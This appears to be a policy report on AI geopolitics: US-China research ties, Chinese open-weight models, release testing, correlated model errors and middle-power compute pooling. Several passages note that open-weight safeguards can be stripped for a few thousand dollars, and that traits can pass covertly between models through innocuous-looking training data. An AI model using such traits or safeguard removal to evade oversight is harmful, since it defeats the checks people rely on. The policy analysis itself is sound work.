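4. A student's visa covers the whole degree, and any security check looks at the project as well as the passport.
5. Scientists can correct an honest omission without penalty for a fixed period.

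A drawback of fixed terms is that a harmless project can become sensitive halfway through. Officials need a way to stop such a project, but they should have to name the danger in writing. Longer visas would also benefit the host country, even if some students later went home. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, points out that these students first spend years producing papers and patents at American institutions.

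### Working through bridge countries

A bridge country can bring together scientists whose own governments make direct cooperation difficult. Suppose Canada leads a project on ways of testing AI models. Canada pays for the shared work, the United States and China each pay only for their own scientists, and all data stay on Canadian servers. The project would help ease competition between the two powers, and it would help keep national AI innovation varied because Canada would gain expertise of its own.

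American rules could easily prevent this. The Wolf Amendment covers only two-country projects. If the new grant rules keep that limit, scientists might still be able to meet in a project that Canada leads, but not if the rules cover all joint work. Wagner and Simon's stricter version of the yellow category has a similar problem, because it would admit only the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) and a few selected others. Of the six countries that moved toward both poles, only Canada is in the Five Eyes.

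Gallo and colleagues think the European Union is particularly well placed to be a bridge. Its members have useful ties to both sides, but its largest research countries have been drifting apart. A joint European programme would first have to repair the links between those countries. Otherwise, France, Italy and the Netherlands would have to do the work separately.

Host countries also have to guard against leaks. If code leaks through a laboratory in Paris, the United States will probably restrict France too, and France will no longer be able to host work between the two sides. Hosts should therefore apply the same red list as their partners and record who used which data. Even then, they may come under pressure to choose a side.

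### How to tell that a policy is failing

A well-aimed policy reduces joint work in red fields and leaves green fields alone. Each warning sign also has a harmless explanation, which officials should check before changing the rules:

| Sign | Where to look | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work falls in safe fields | American papers with China in green fields, compared with American papers with Europe | Chinese researchers need fewer foreign partners |
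| Researchers leave or stop coming | Visa applications, doctoral enrolments, and where earlier graduates now work | Better jobs at home |
| Scientists censor themselves | Grant applications, abandoned topics, anonymous surveys | Research fashions change |

Self-censorship is the hardest to detect because, unlike a refused visa or cancelled grant, it leaves no record. Wagner found that Chinese-affiliated computer scientists used fewer security-related words in titles and abstracts after 2018, while such words became more common worldwide. They may have changed what they study or only how they describe it. Changing only the descriptions would be worse for security, because officials who search for sensitive projects by keyword would miss some of them.

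Surveys can reveal problems that publication records miss. ABC 17 News reported that in one survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. Papers appear years after scientists decide whom to work with, so a university that repeats such questions every year could notice the problem well before joint papers decline.

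## Using open-weight models as a shared base

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives other countries a finished product, while a joint paper describes how to build one. Those countries can adapt the model to another language or task and keep it for good. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

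The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that a fully open-source model comes with its code and training data as well as its weights. Without the data, a Korean laboratory can adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on.

In June a single letter from Washington led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 everywhere. A letter could not do the same to Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). A government can forbid its own agencies to use Kimi K3, but it cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. Developers also lose control of a model once they release its weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at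 the right chokepoints.

### How far Chinese models have spread

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin's list includes GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026). Their share of the world's AI workloads reportedly rose from about 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

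Both figures are rough. An engineer's test machine may download the same model a hundred times, while a bank may download it once and serve a million customers. The workload estimate is even less certain because nobody has a full view of what companies run on their own servers. Derivatives, the new models that developers build from published ones, are better evidence of what people rely on. About half of South Korea's new model releases in 2026 were built on Chinese models. American companies also build on them. The coding platform Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to a news story on Slashdot.

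Hedlin reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. That gap may depend partly on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October. By the company's own account, they reduced how much of its models' reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on American models' answers, their next releases may fall further behind.

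### The case that openness eases the rivalry

Open models are the most concrete support for the Chinese government's claim that AI should be an international public good. A country without a frontier laboratory can get a model nearly as good as the best and keep using it without permission from either AI power. Its government then has less reason to fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI". He meant that attackers may have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries have far more of it than anyone else. OpenAI's models had attacked his own company in July, taking about 17,600 separate actions. According to Stanciuc's *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*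 (2026), his team first tried closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead used Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

Delangue had also said in an earlier interview that his team needed an open model because it had to keep sensitive private data on its own computers. The Chinese state media site 国际在线 summarised the interview in *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026) ("Hugging Face CEO: on using Chinese AI models, the US should not cripple itself").

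Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has an interest in defending them. Closed developers could solve part of his problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But his case is strong here, because the June order took Mythos 5 away from those defenders too, and vetting doesn't help a team that can't send its data to another company. He overstates the case when he says that a model of Chinese origin is completely safe to use in the United States because Americans can run it themselves. Any fault the model learned in training stays in the weights, even though running it locally keeps the data at home.

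Openness could also change how hard developers race. The policy writer Dean Ball has criticized open-weight models as "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this, arguing that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, the effect he criticizes would be an advantage for anyone who wants to lower competitive pressure. A company has less reason to skip safety tests to be first if customers can download something almost as good a few months later.

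The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests a limit to this advantage. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5. Suppose open models spread the benefits of success and halve the enmity to 0.4. The safety level rises to 0.75 if the lead shrinks to 0.3, but falls to 0.25 if the lead shrinks to 0.1 because the leader's best methods are now public.

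A developer that publishes a model six months after finishing it gives little help to its closest rival, which probably has something as good already, but hospitals, universities and small companies still benefit. Publishing the most advanced model as soon as it is ready helps these groups a little sooner, but it also helps the closest rival.

### Dangerous skills that nobody can recall

In September an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Americans had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, the US standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Both findings appear in a November report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote with the House's committee on the Chinese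 Communist Party. According to the report, users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, but their own example shows a lag of five months, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Even a six-month lag may never have been safe. It gives defenders roughly six months to find and repair the flaws that a new closed model can exploit before anyone can run an equally skilled model without restrictions, and many hospitals and small utilities take longer than that to update their software.

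Attackers already use open models. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with other tools. But a company that serves a closed model can spot suspicious use and close the account, while people can run an open model without an account.

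Zhipu made both the model that helped to defend Hugging Face and the one that worries NIST. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws in their own code first. Health services can't protect a population from a pathogen as quickly as developers can patch software. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a much stronger argument for publishing models with strong cyber skills than for publishing models that can help to design a pathogen. *Beyond the Binary* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise calls for a path between fully open and fully closed models, because developers can't recall what they release.

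### Giving models away to win customers

Chinese companies publish weights partly for commercial reasons. Alibaba's free Qwen models draw developers to its paid cloud service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. In August 2025 DeepSeek published a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers could run its latest major model on the day it was released this spring. Sharma, who describes all of this, expects the models to bring customers to Chinese hardware.

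The Chinese government encourages this. According to the House report, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

American politicians compare Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but the approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Sharma thinks the comparison fails for the weights themselves, since the supplier can't control a copy once someone has downloaded it. The comparison fits the chips, cloud services and training courses around the models much better. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI,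 which was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, which suggests that it was not fully independent of either AI power.

Users of open-weight models also depend on future releases. A ministry can keep Kimi K3 indefinitely, but in two years it will want a better model, and only a few companies can supply one. China's draft export controls exempt published technology and promise simpler licensing for new open-source exports. The licensing matters more, because nobody can recall technology that is already published. If Beijing started refusing licences for its best models, foreign users would keep the models they had but slowly fall behind.

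American companies have similar motives. Meta put a commercial restriction in its Llama licence, and Nvidia supports open models because people who run them buy its chips. These motives do not make a free model less useful. The user's main concern is how hard it is to switch to another model. Sharma describes this dependence as still shallow, because porting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. A government can check whether the dependence is growing by moving one public service to a different base model each year and recording whether the cost rises.

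### The American debate

Zhou writes that by mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models in general or put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. The administration had reportedly been considering listing Moonshot and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter against broad restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed some days late, and Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, had not signed by late July, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). All of these companies have something to gain from the position they took.

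The existing restrictions cover what the government itself buys and uses. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

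Two proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software built on a restricted Chinese model, even if an American company wrote the software. The Senate's version of the next defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and others. It would also bar "derivative models", which developers make by retraining, merging or compressing the originals, or by training a new model on their answers. The clause would presumably cover the Nvidia version of GLM that Hugging Face used, so military cyber defenders could not use it as Delangue's team did.

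Sharma believes a general ban on downloads may not be lawful. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

Restrictions on American open models would probably reduce diversity without making the world much safer. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train their own models, so they would build on Chinese open models instead. The American open-weight initiative proposed in the House report would increase diversity by adding another base. Private companies have begun adding such bases. In October the start-up Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam.

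### What to publish and who should check it

Developers first have to decide which models to publish, and neither nationality nor size is a good guide. American policy currently relies on nationality, since the administration has reportedly exempted American companies' open-weight models from its voluntary safety reviews (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. That seems right, since a model that nobody can recall needs, if anything, more testing before release than one its developer can switch off.

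The testing also has to be different. A closed model's safeguards are part of the product, so it makes sense to test them. An open model's safeguards last only until somebody spends a few thousand dollars. Testers should therefore remove them first, train the model further on material from a dangerous field, and see what it can do then. A release could follow these steps, with the periods as placeholders:

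1. The developer and an outside tester examine the model without its safeguards.
2. If it has no serious dangerous skill, the developer publishes it at once.
3. If it has strong cyber skills, vetted defenders in many countries get it 90 days early to look for flaws in their own systems.
4. If it gives real help with biological weapons, the developer keeps the weights private and may publish a smaller version without that knowledge.

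The delay in the third step inconveniences users only slightly and gives slow organisations more time to prepare. It fails if another developer publishes an equally capable model without waiting, so the United States and China would both have to ask their companies to wait. Their talks could cover this timing without discussing whether China should publish models at all.

Licences can do less than people hope. Criminals will ignore a clause that forbids criminal use. A clause like Moonshot's, which makes large hosts negotiate, helps pay for the next model but also lets the developer decide which cloud company in Indonesia or Brazil may offer the current one. For a shared base, the better licence lets anyone host the model and guarantees that the terms for an existing version will never change.

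Governments could also act through hosts, meaning the websites and cloud companies that distribute models or run them for customers. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff proposed in December 2026, would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An American rule on release can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, but a rule on hosting could at least keep uncertified models off American clouds. The auditors' certificates that MacCarthy has proposed would work for this, because a Chinese model could earn one by passing the same tests as an American one. Making hosts liable only for Chinese models would be much cruder, and cautious hosts would probably drop harmless models too.

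Certification cannot stop people from downloading a model from a host in another country, and there are far too many derivatives to audit each one fully. South Korean developers alone published about 230 models a month on Hugging Face in early 2026. Auditors could certify each base thoroughly and give its derivatives a short automatic check, with a full audit only when somebody has added training in a dangerous field. Testing the base without safeguards already shows most of what an ordinary derivative can do.

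Hosts and buyers would need to know which base a model came from. The House report says developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The committees want this list mainly to find Chinese models, but it would be just as useful to a government that wants to know how many of its services could fail together.

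### Many models, few bases

If a farmer plants a single variety of wheat, one disease can destroy the whole crop. Algorithmic monoculture is the equivalent in computing, where many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm or closely related ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers choosing between job applicants. It shows that hiring can get worse overall when both use the same algorithm, even if the algorithm judges applicants more accurately than either employer, because both then make the same mistakes.

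Several experiments in 2025 tested how alike language models are. One experiment, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more similar errors, but large, accurate models also made similar errors when different companies had built them in different ways.

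Models show the same tendency in open-ended tasks. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Such narrowness is harmless in a metaphor but might do harm in legal or medical advice.

Models built on the same base can also pass traits to one another through training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases. A developer that trains a national model on text from another model with the same base could therefore give it a trait that nobody can find by reading the text.

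Models adapted from the same base can share its blind spots, which makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose six countries each use their own model to check prescriptions, and each model misses 5% of dangerous drug combinations. If the models are independent, the chance that all six miss a given combination is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million. Now suppose all six models are adapted from a base that misses 4% of combinations, and no country's adaptation repairs this blind spot. If each adapted model also misses about 1% of the rest, it still misses about 5% overall, but the chance that all six miss a given combination rises to 4%.

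The table adds a case in which three countries use one base and three use another, with independent blind spots:

| Chance that a given combination gets past | Six independent models | Two bases | One base |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one country's model | 26.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| At least three countries' models | 0.2% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| All six models | 1 in 64 million | 0.16% | 4.0% |

Testing each country's model separately would show the same 5% error rate in all three columns. With a shared base, a given combination is less likely to get past any country's model, but one that gets past one model tends to get past them all, so no country's system can alert the others. Adding a second base cuts the chance that every country fails by a factor of 25. It also nearly doubles the chance that half the countries fail together, because either base can cause that. A second base therefore helps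 most when the unaffected countries can warn the rest.

The first column is too optimistic for real models, given what Kim and colleagues found. Models trained on much the same internet text will share some blind spots whoever builds them, and distillation probably adds more. But a shared base can be easier to repair, since whoever finds a fault can tell everyone who uses the base. Users have to install the repair themselves, because the developer of an open model can't update their copies.

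In South Korea, 46.8% of new releases are built on Qwen, so the chance that two releases picked at random both come from that family is about 22%. Qwen includes many versions, though, so the two need not share every flaw. Southeast Asian developers have been more careful, deliberately mixing American and Chinese bases in their main regional models. A jointly built public model, such as Switzerland's Apertus, could add a base that belongs to neither AI power.

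Government offices can share a model. For services where a shared mistake would be serious, however, a government could keep two models with different bases and compare them on real cases before relying on the second as a backup. If each gets 50 out of 1,000 cases wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on only two or three of the same cases. If both are wrong on 40, the second model provides little backup, regardless of which country built it.

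## Pooling capacity among middle powers

A government that wants a second model as a backup can train one itself, train one with partners or download a published one. It has similar choices for computing power, test centres and other parts of the AI stack. No middle power can afford to do everything alone, so a sovereign AI policy is mainly a choice of which parts to own, which to share and which to buy.

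### What to own, share and buy

Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or ten do, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that middle powers should train models together. If ten countries each trained their own $1 billion model, they would spend $10 billion in total, but if they split the cost of one model equally, each would spend $100 million. Sharing saves much less on running the model, so each country can run it in its own data centres and under its own laws.

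A government also has to consider what would happen if a supplier withdrew. An office can manage without a translation tool for a week, but a hospital may have to postpone operations if it loses the system that checks prescriptions. With both considerations in mind, a typical middle power might divide the stack like this:

| Part of the stack | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, grid data, factory data | Own | Nobody else can replace them |
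| A small team that can test, install and replace models | Own | The country needs it to judge everything it buys |
| Base models, large training runs, test centres | Share | The fixed cost is high and every partner can use the result |
| AI chips | Buy jointly and keep a reserve | Few companies can make them, and big orders get better terms |
| Office assistants, coding tools | Buy | Suppliers compete, and a short interruption does little harm |

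### Four routes for a single country

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four ways to gain more control over AI: specialise, align, share or hedge.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. Chatham House advises governments to audit their supply chains, invest in only one or two areas, and give officials the power to block foreign takeovers. Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for just over $500 million, a sale Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Specialising is difficult because nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s as ASML is now.

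Aligning means committing to one AI power's technology in return for good terms. The United Arab Emirates offered capital, energy and a useful location, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. This route is quick, but it shuts the country out of the rival's technology and leaves it dependent on one government's goodwill. Chatham House therefore recommends a written agreement on when the AI power may suspend access. That advice has looked better since June, when an American order cut off allied users of two models along with everyone else.

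Middle powers can pool money, rules and purchasing, as EU countries do. Chatham House thinks small groups may find this easier than the whole EU. For example, the Gulf states could pool their energy, and the Nordic countries could build data centres together in their cool climates. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) likewise favours partnerships between countries with complementary strengths.

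Hedging means buying from several foreign suppliers and building domestic systems only where independence is essential. Chatham House names Japan and Singapore as good candidates, because hedging requires skilled engineers to make the different systems work together and skilled buyers to avoid gradual lock-in. Hedging can also make every supplier suspicious.

Specialising and sharing can both add something new to the world's AI systems. Aligning adds almost nothing, and hedging mostly helps keep existing suppliers in business. But few countries need to choose one route for everything, because they can choose separately for each layer of AI technology. Japan, for example, buys American processors, builds its own robotics models and could train a base model with South Korea.

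### A frontier developer with many owners

Abecassis and colleagues propose the most ambitious form of sharing, a joint developer set up by middle powers (which they call "bridge powers") to build frontier models. They compare it with three alternatives. Imported closed models are competitive, but their owners can withdraw them. Open models are cheap, but they lag behind and developers might stop releasing them. National champions each pay for much the same infrastructure and still fall behind.

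The joint developer would have a few core sites, fewer than it has member countries, because researchers work better in large groups and computing in large clusters. Members would contribute money, processors, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion. Appointed managers would make the daily decisions, and member governments would oversee them. The developer would bet on new algorithms and reliability rather than try to match American spending. Hospitals and banks need that reliability before they can hand important work to AI.

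Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count would include a researcher who left India or France decades ago and has worked in California since, and citations reflect past work. The figure shows that many leading researchers have ties to middle powers, but not how many would move back.

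The timetable has also slipped. The blueprint relied on having five huge European data centres by 2027, but none is now likely to open before mid-2028. Meanwhile, American competitors are spending more. The blueprint projected that they would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Brookings puts the 2026 capital spending of just five of them at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI.

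Even a developer that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with trained staff, good data sets and useful infrastructure. But Abecassis and colleagues also argue that only frontier-level models would free members from dependence. If they are right, a partial success would be an expensive way to get things members could have bought separately. The other two designs instead assume that a country can be reasonably safe without reaching the frontier.

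### Pooling some layers and leaving others

Brookings calls its design "modular sovereignty". Partners would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power, testing and carefully governed data sets. Each country would keep control of applications, languages and how its own hospitals or factories use AI. The group would keep buying American processors and would use Chinese open models where it could do so securely.

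Brookings wants the partners to concentrate on AI for machines and industry, especially for critical services such as power grids, railways and hospitals. They can't beat China on price there, but a regulator may refuse to let a Chinese company control a water system at any price, which gives trusted suppliers a market. Competing manufacturers could also improve a shared model without sharing their data, through federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own site and sends back only the changes.

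Public purchasing is the most original part of the design. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed half a percent of that to AI systems built by the partners, suppliers would have €10 billion of orders every year. That equals the total public contribution to the EU's planned AI data centres, and most of it would come from existing budgets. Companies can borrow against firm orders, and early customers produce the operating data that industrial models need. Suppliers from Europe, Japan and Korea could bid for public contracts in all three markets.

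World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the partners would have to rely on security exceptions. The plan would also cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, according to Brookings, which acknowledges that European and national funds can plausibly supply only tens of billions. A joint European bond could fill part of the gap, but changes to the EU's budget and revenue require unanimity.

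### Strong in rules, weak in production

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) ask which countries could usefully pool capacity. They rate the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India as Leader, Strong, Emerging or Minimal on two scorecards.

The first scorecard covers production and has eleven layers, from minerals and energy to models and capital. The second covers a country's ability to control AI that others have made. It has seven levers:

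- writing legal requirements directly into software and purchasing;
- deciding which models may process which data, and where the work goes if one fails;
- testing models independently;
- making agreements that let data cross borders without giving up rights to them;
- tracking the risks that build up when organisations deploy AI faster than they can test it;
- pooling computing power;
- using the size of the market to set conditions for foreign companies.

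The EU is a Leader on five of these seven levers but only Emerging or Minimal in nine of the eleven production layers. Its only Leader grade in production, for chipmaking equipment, rests almost entirely on ASML. Taiwan is a Leader in chip fabrication but Minimal on all seven levers. India is mostly Emerging or Minimal in production, but it leads on data agreements because its citizens can already share financial records with lenders through a common consent system. The AI powers score well on most of the levers and most of the production layers.

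García-Herrero and Dutta conclude that middle powers should pursue "coordinated specialisation", in which each deepens what it does best and shares it under common rules. The EU would contribute its regulation and lithography, Taiwan its factories, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its experience with data rules and India its large digital public systems. Their model is Airbus, for which France built airframes, Britain wings, Germany fuselage sections and Spain tails.

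The group would also pool a modest amount of computing power so that a country that loses a supplier can continue its essential work while it negotiates. Rules alone are not enough, since the EU's AI Act could not prevent the June withdrawal. García-Herrero and Dutta claim only that the pool makes dependence reversible.

The main finding is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. It covers only five economies besides the two AI powers, and South Korea is a partial exception, with leading memory chip makers and a broad AI law that took effect in January 2026. Pooled computing is classed as a governance lever even though it consists of hardware. The grades also depend on judgement. The Brookings study by Tanner and colleagues has the EU leading in every layer except computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with nine weak layers out of eleven. A government considering a partnership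 should grade itself and its partners again for each project.

### Contracts first or rules first

Members may leave a coalition once they no longer need it. If South Korea built enough computing power for itself, it could stop sharing and still benefit from the group's market influence. García-Herrero and Dutta do not resolve this problem, though they think binding rules and published measurements would help. They want members to sign an agreement on data, testing, intellectual property and disputes before they build anything. Otherwise, a country that relies on a partner's data centre under the partner's rules has only replaced one dependence with another.

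Brookings draws nearly the opposite lesson from European experience. Airbus had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivery, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a European project to link data and cloud services, had a standards association and little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. After years of work on standards, it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings proposes that a few governments and companies fund a first project around Japan's Noetra and admit others later.

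The two positions can be combined. The partners could sign a short agreement that covers one product and takes effect only once governments have ordered a minimum amount of it. Under Brookings' rule that access depends on contribution, a country that later withdrew its processors would lose access to everyone else's.

| Design | Own | Share | Buy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four routes | One or two specialities | Purchasing, research and perhaps computing | Most of the stack | Little detail on running joint projects |
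| Joint frontier developer | Applications | A frontier model and the means to build it | Chips | It must keep up with a moving frontier |
| Modular sovereignty | Deployment and sector uses | Large training runs, testing, data and orders | Processors, useful open models | It costs far more than governments have offered |
| Coordinated specialisation | Each member's speciality | Rules, market power and a modest fallback | Most chips and models in normal times | Strong members may leave |

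### What the programmes have delivered

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, is the best evidence that countries can share expensive machines. It has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", which support start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Its largest machines, such as Germany's JUPITER with about 24,000 processors, are useful for research but small by frontier standards.

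Other programmes have produced less hardware but more models, or only plans:

| Programme | Delivered so far | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Shared supercomputers and support for small companies | A machine large enough for frontier work |
| EU gigafactories | A call for tenders | Any working site |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | An open model, published with its training data | Frontier-level performance |
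| Noetra (Japan) | 44 investors and a plan for a large cluster | A general model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030 |
| South Korea's model programme | Four notable models in the first half of 2026 | Parity with the best American and Chinese models |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | A deal between a Canadian and a German developer | Evidence that they have stopped duplicating work |

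South Korea's programme has been the quickest. The government supports several groups of companies and eliminates some as the programme proceeds. This competition within one country works well for speed, but the government pays several teams to build similar things. Switzerland's Apertus is also a national project, but other countries can build on it without negotiating because its developers published everything.

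The deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha pools capacity by combining two companies, which is much faster than writing a treaty between two governments but gives governments less say over the result. A buyer from an AI power could one day take over both developers at once, so Chatham House's advice on blocking takeovers applies here too.

The gigafactories are the largest pooled project, and their financing is unusual. The EU opened the call on 30 July 2026 for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI processors each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). By then, eighteen member states had signed up to buy computing time jointly, the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports. The process works like this:

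1. A group of companies finances and builds a site, which costs at least €4–5 billion.
2. When it opens, the EU buys computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.
3. The participating states buy at least as much again.
4. The companies sell the rest to other customers.

If the equipment at a large site cost €4 billion, the EU would pay at most €680 million. If the states matched that, public buyers would cover about a third of the cost, and they would pay only after somebody else had built the site. This protects taxpayers from paying for an empty building, but it leaves private investors with most of the risk.

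Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that those other customers may be American cloud companies. The rules let them act as anchor customers, and the services they run at a site may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. This makes some sense, because European demand may be too small to fill the sites at first. But Europe could end up subsidising sites used mainly for American services. A clause giving public services first claim on the capacity in an emergency would reduce this risk, provided the contract sets the compensation in advance.

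The call has also run late. The EU moved the first deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then postponed the deadline for the four medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

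### What 5% can buy

The gigafactory programme has a headline value of €30 billion, or about $35 billion. That is 5% of what the five American companies may spend in 2026, but the headline flatters it:

| What counts | Amount | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | $35 billion | 5% |
| Yearly average, if spread over five years | $7 billion | 1% |
| Public money only | $12 billion | 1.7% |
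| Committed EU money, with an equal sum from the states | $2.3 billion | 0.3% |

To compete at the frontier, the programme would need a leading computing cluster, which Abecassis and colleagues project will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, with the cost growing 1.9-fold a year. The programme's $35 billion would buy one such cluster in 2028, with some left for salaries and electricity, but would fall short in 2029, when a cluster would cost $39 billion. Split equally among seven sites, the money would come to $5 billion each, about a quarter of the cost of a leading cluster in 2028.

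These projections extend past trends and could be well off. They may also make training look harder than it is. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A site with 100,000 processors as fast as Nvidia's H100 could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. It could repeat the training of Apertus, which took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, in about two days. The bigger obstacles are that the leading laboratories keep their methods secret and that finding new ones takes many experiments. A European competitor would need a few hundred excellent researchers at least as much as another data center.

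A fallback for essential services is much cheaper. Suppose five million European doctors, engineers and officials each need 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) a day from an AI model, or a trillion a day in total. If one processor produces 1,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time, it produces 43 million a day, so about 23,000 processors would be enough. That is less than a quarter of the number in one large gigafactory. Public buyers cover a third of the cost, and if they received a third of the computing time in return, one large site could meet this demand.

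The estimate is rough, and AI agents that work all day process far more text than people asking questions. At ten times the use, the fallback would need 230,000 processors, or 38% of the 600,000 that the call requires across all seven sites. That is still possible, but public buyers would need more than their one-third share of the capacity, and they would have to reserve it explicitly because other customers would otherwise be using it in an emergency.

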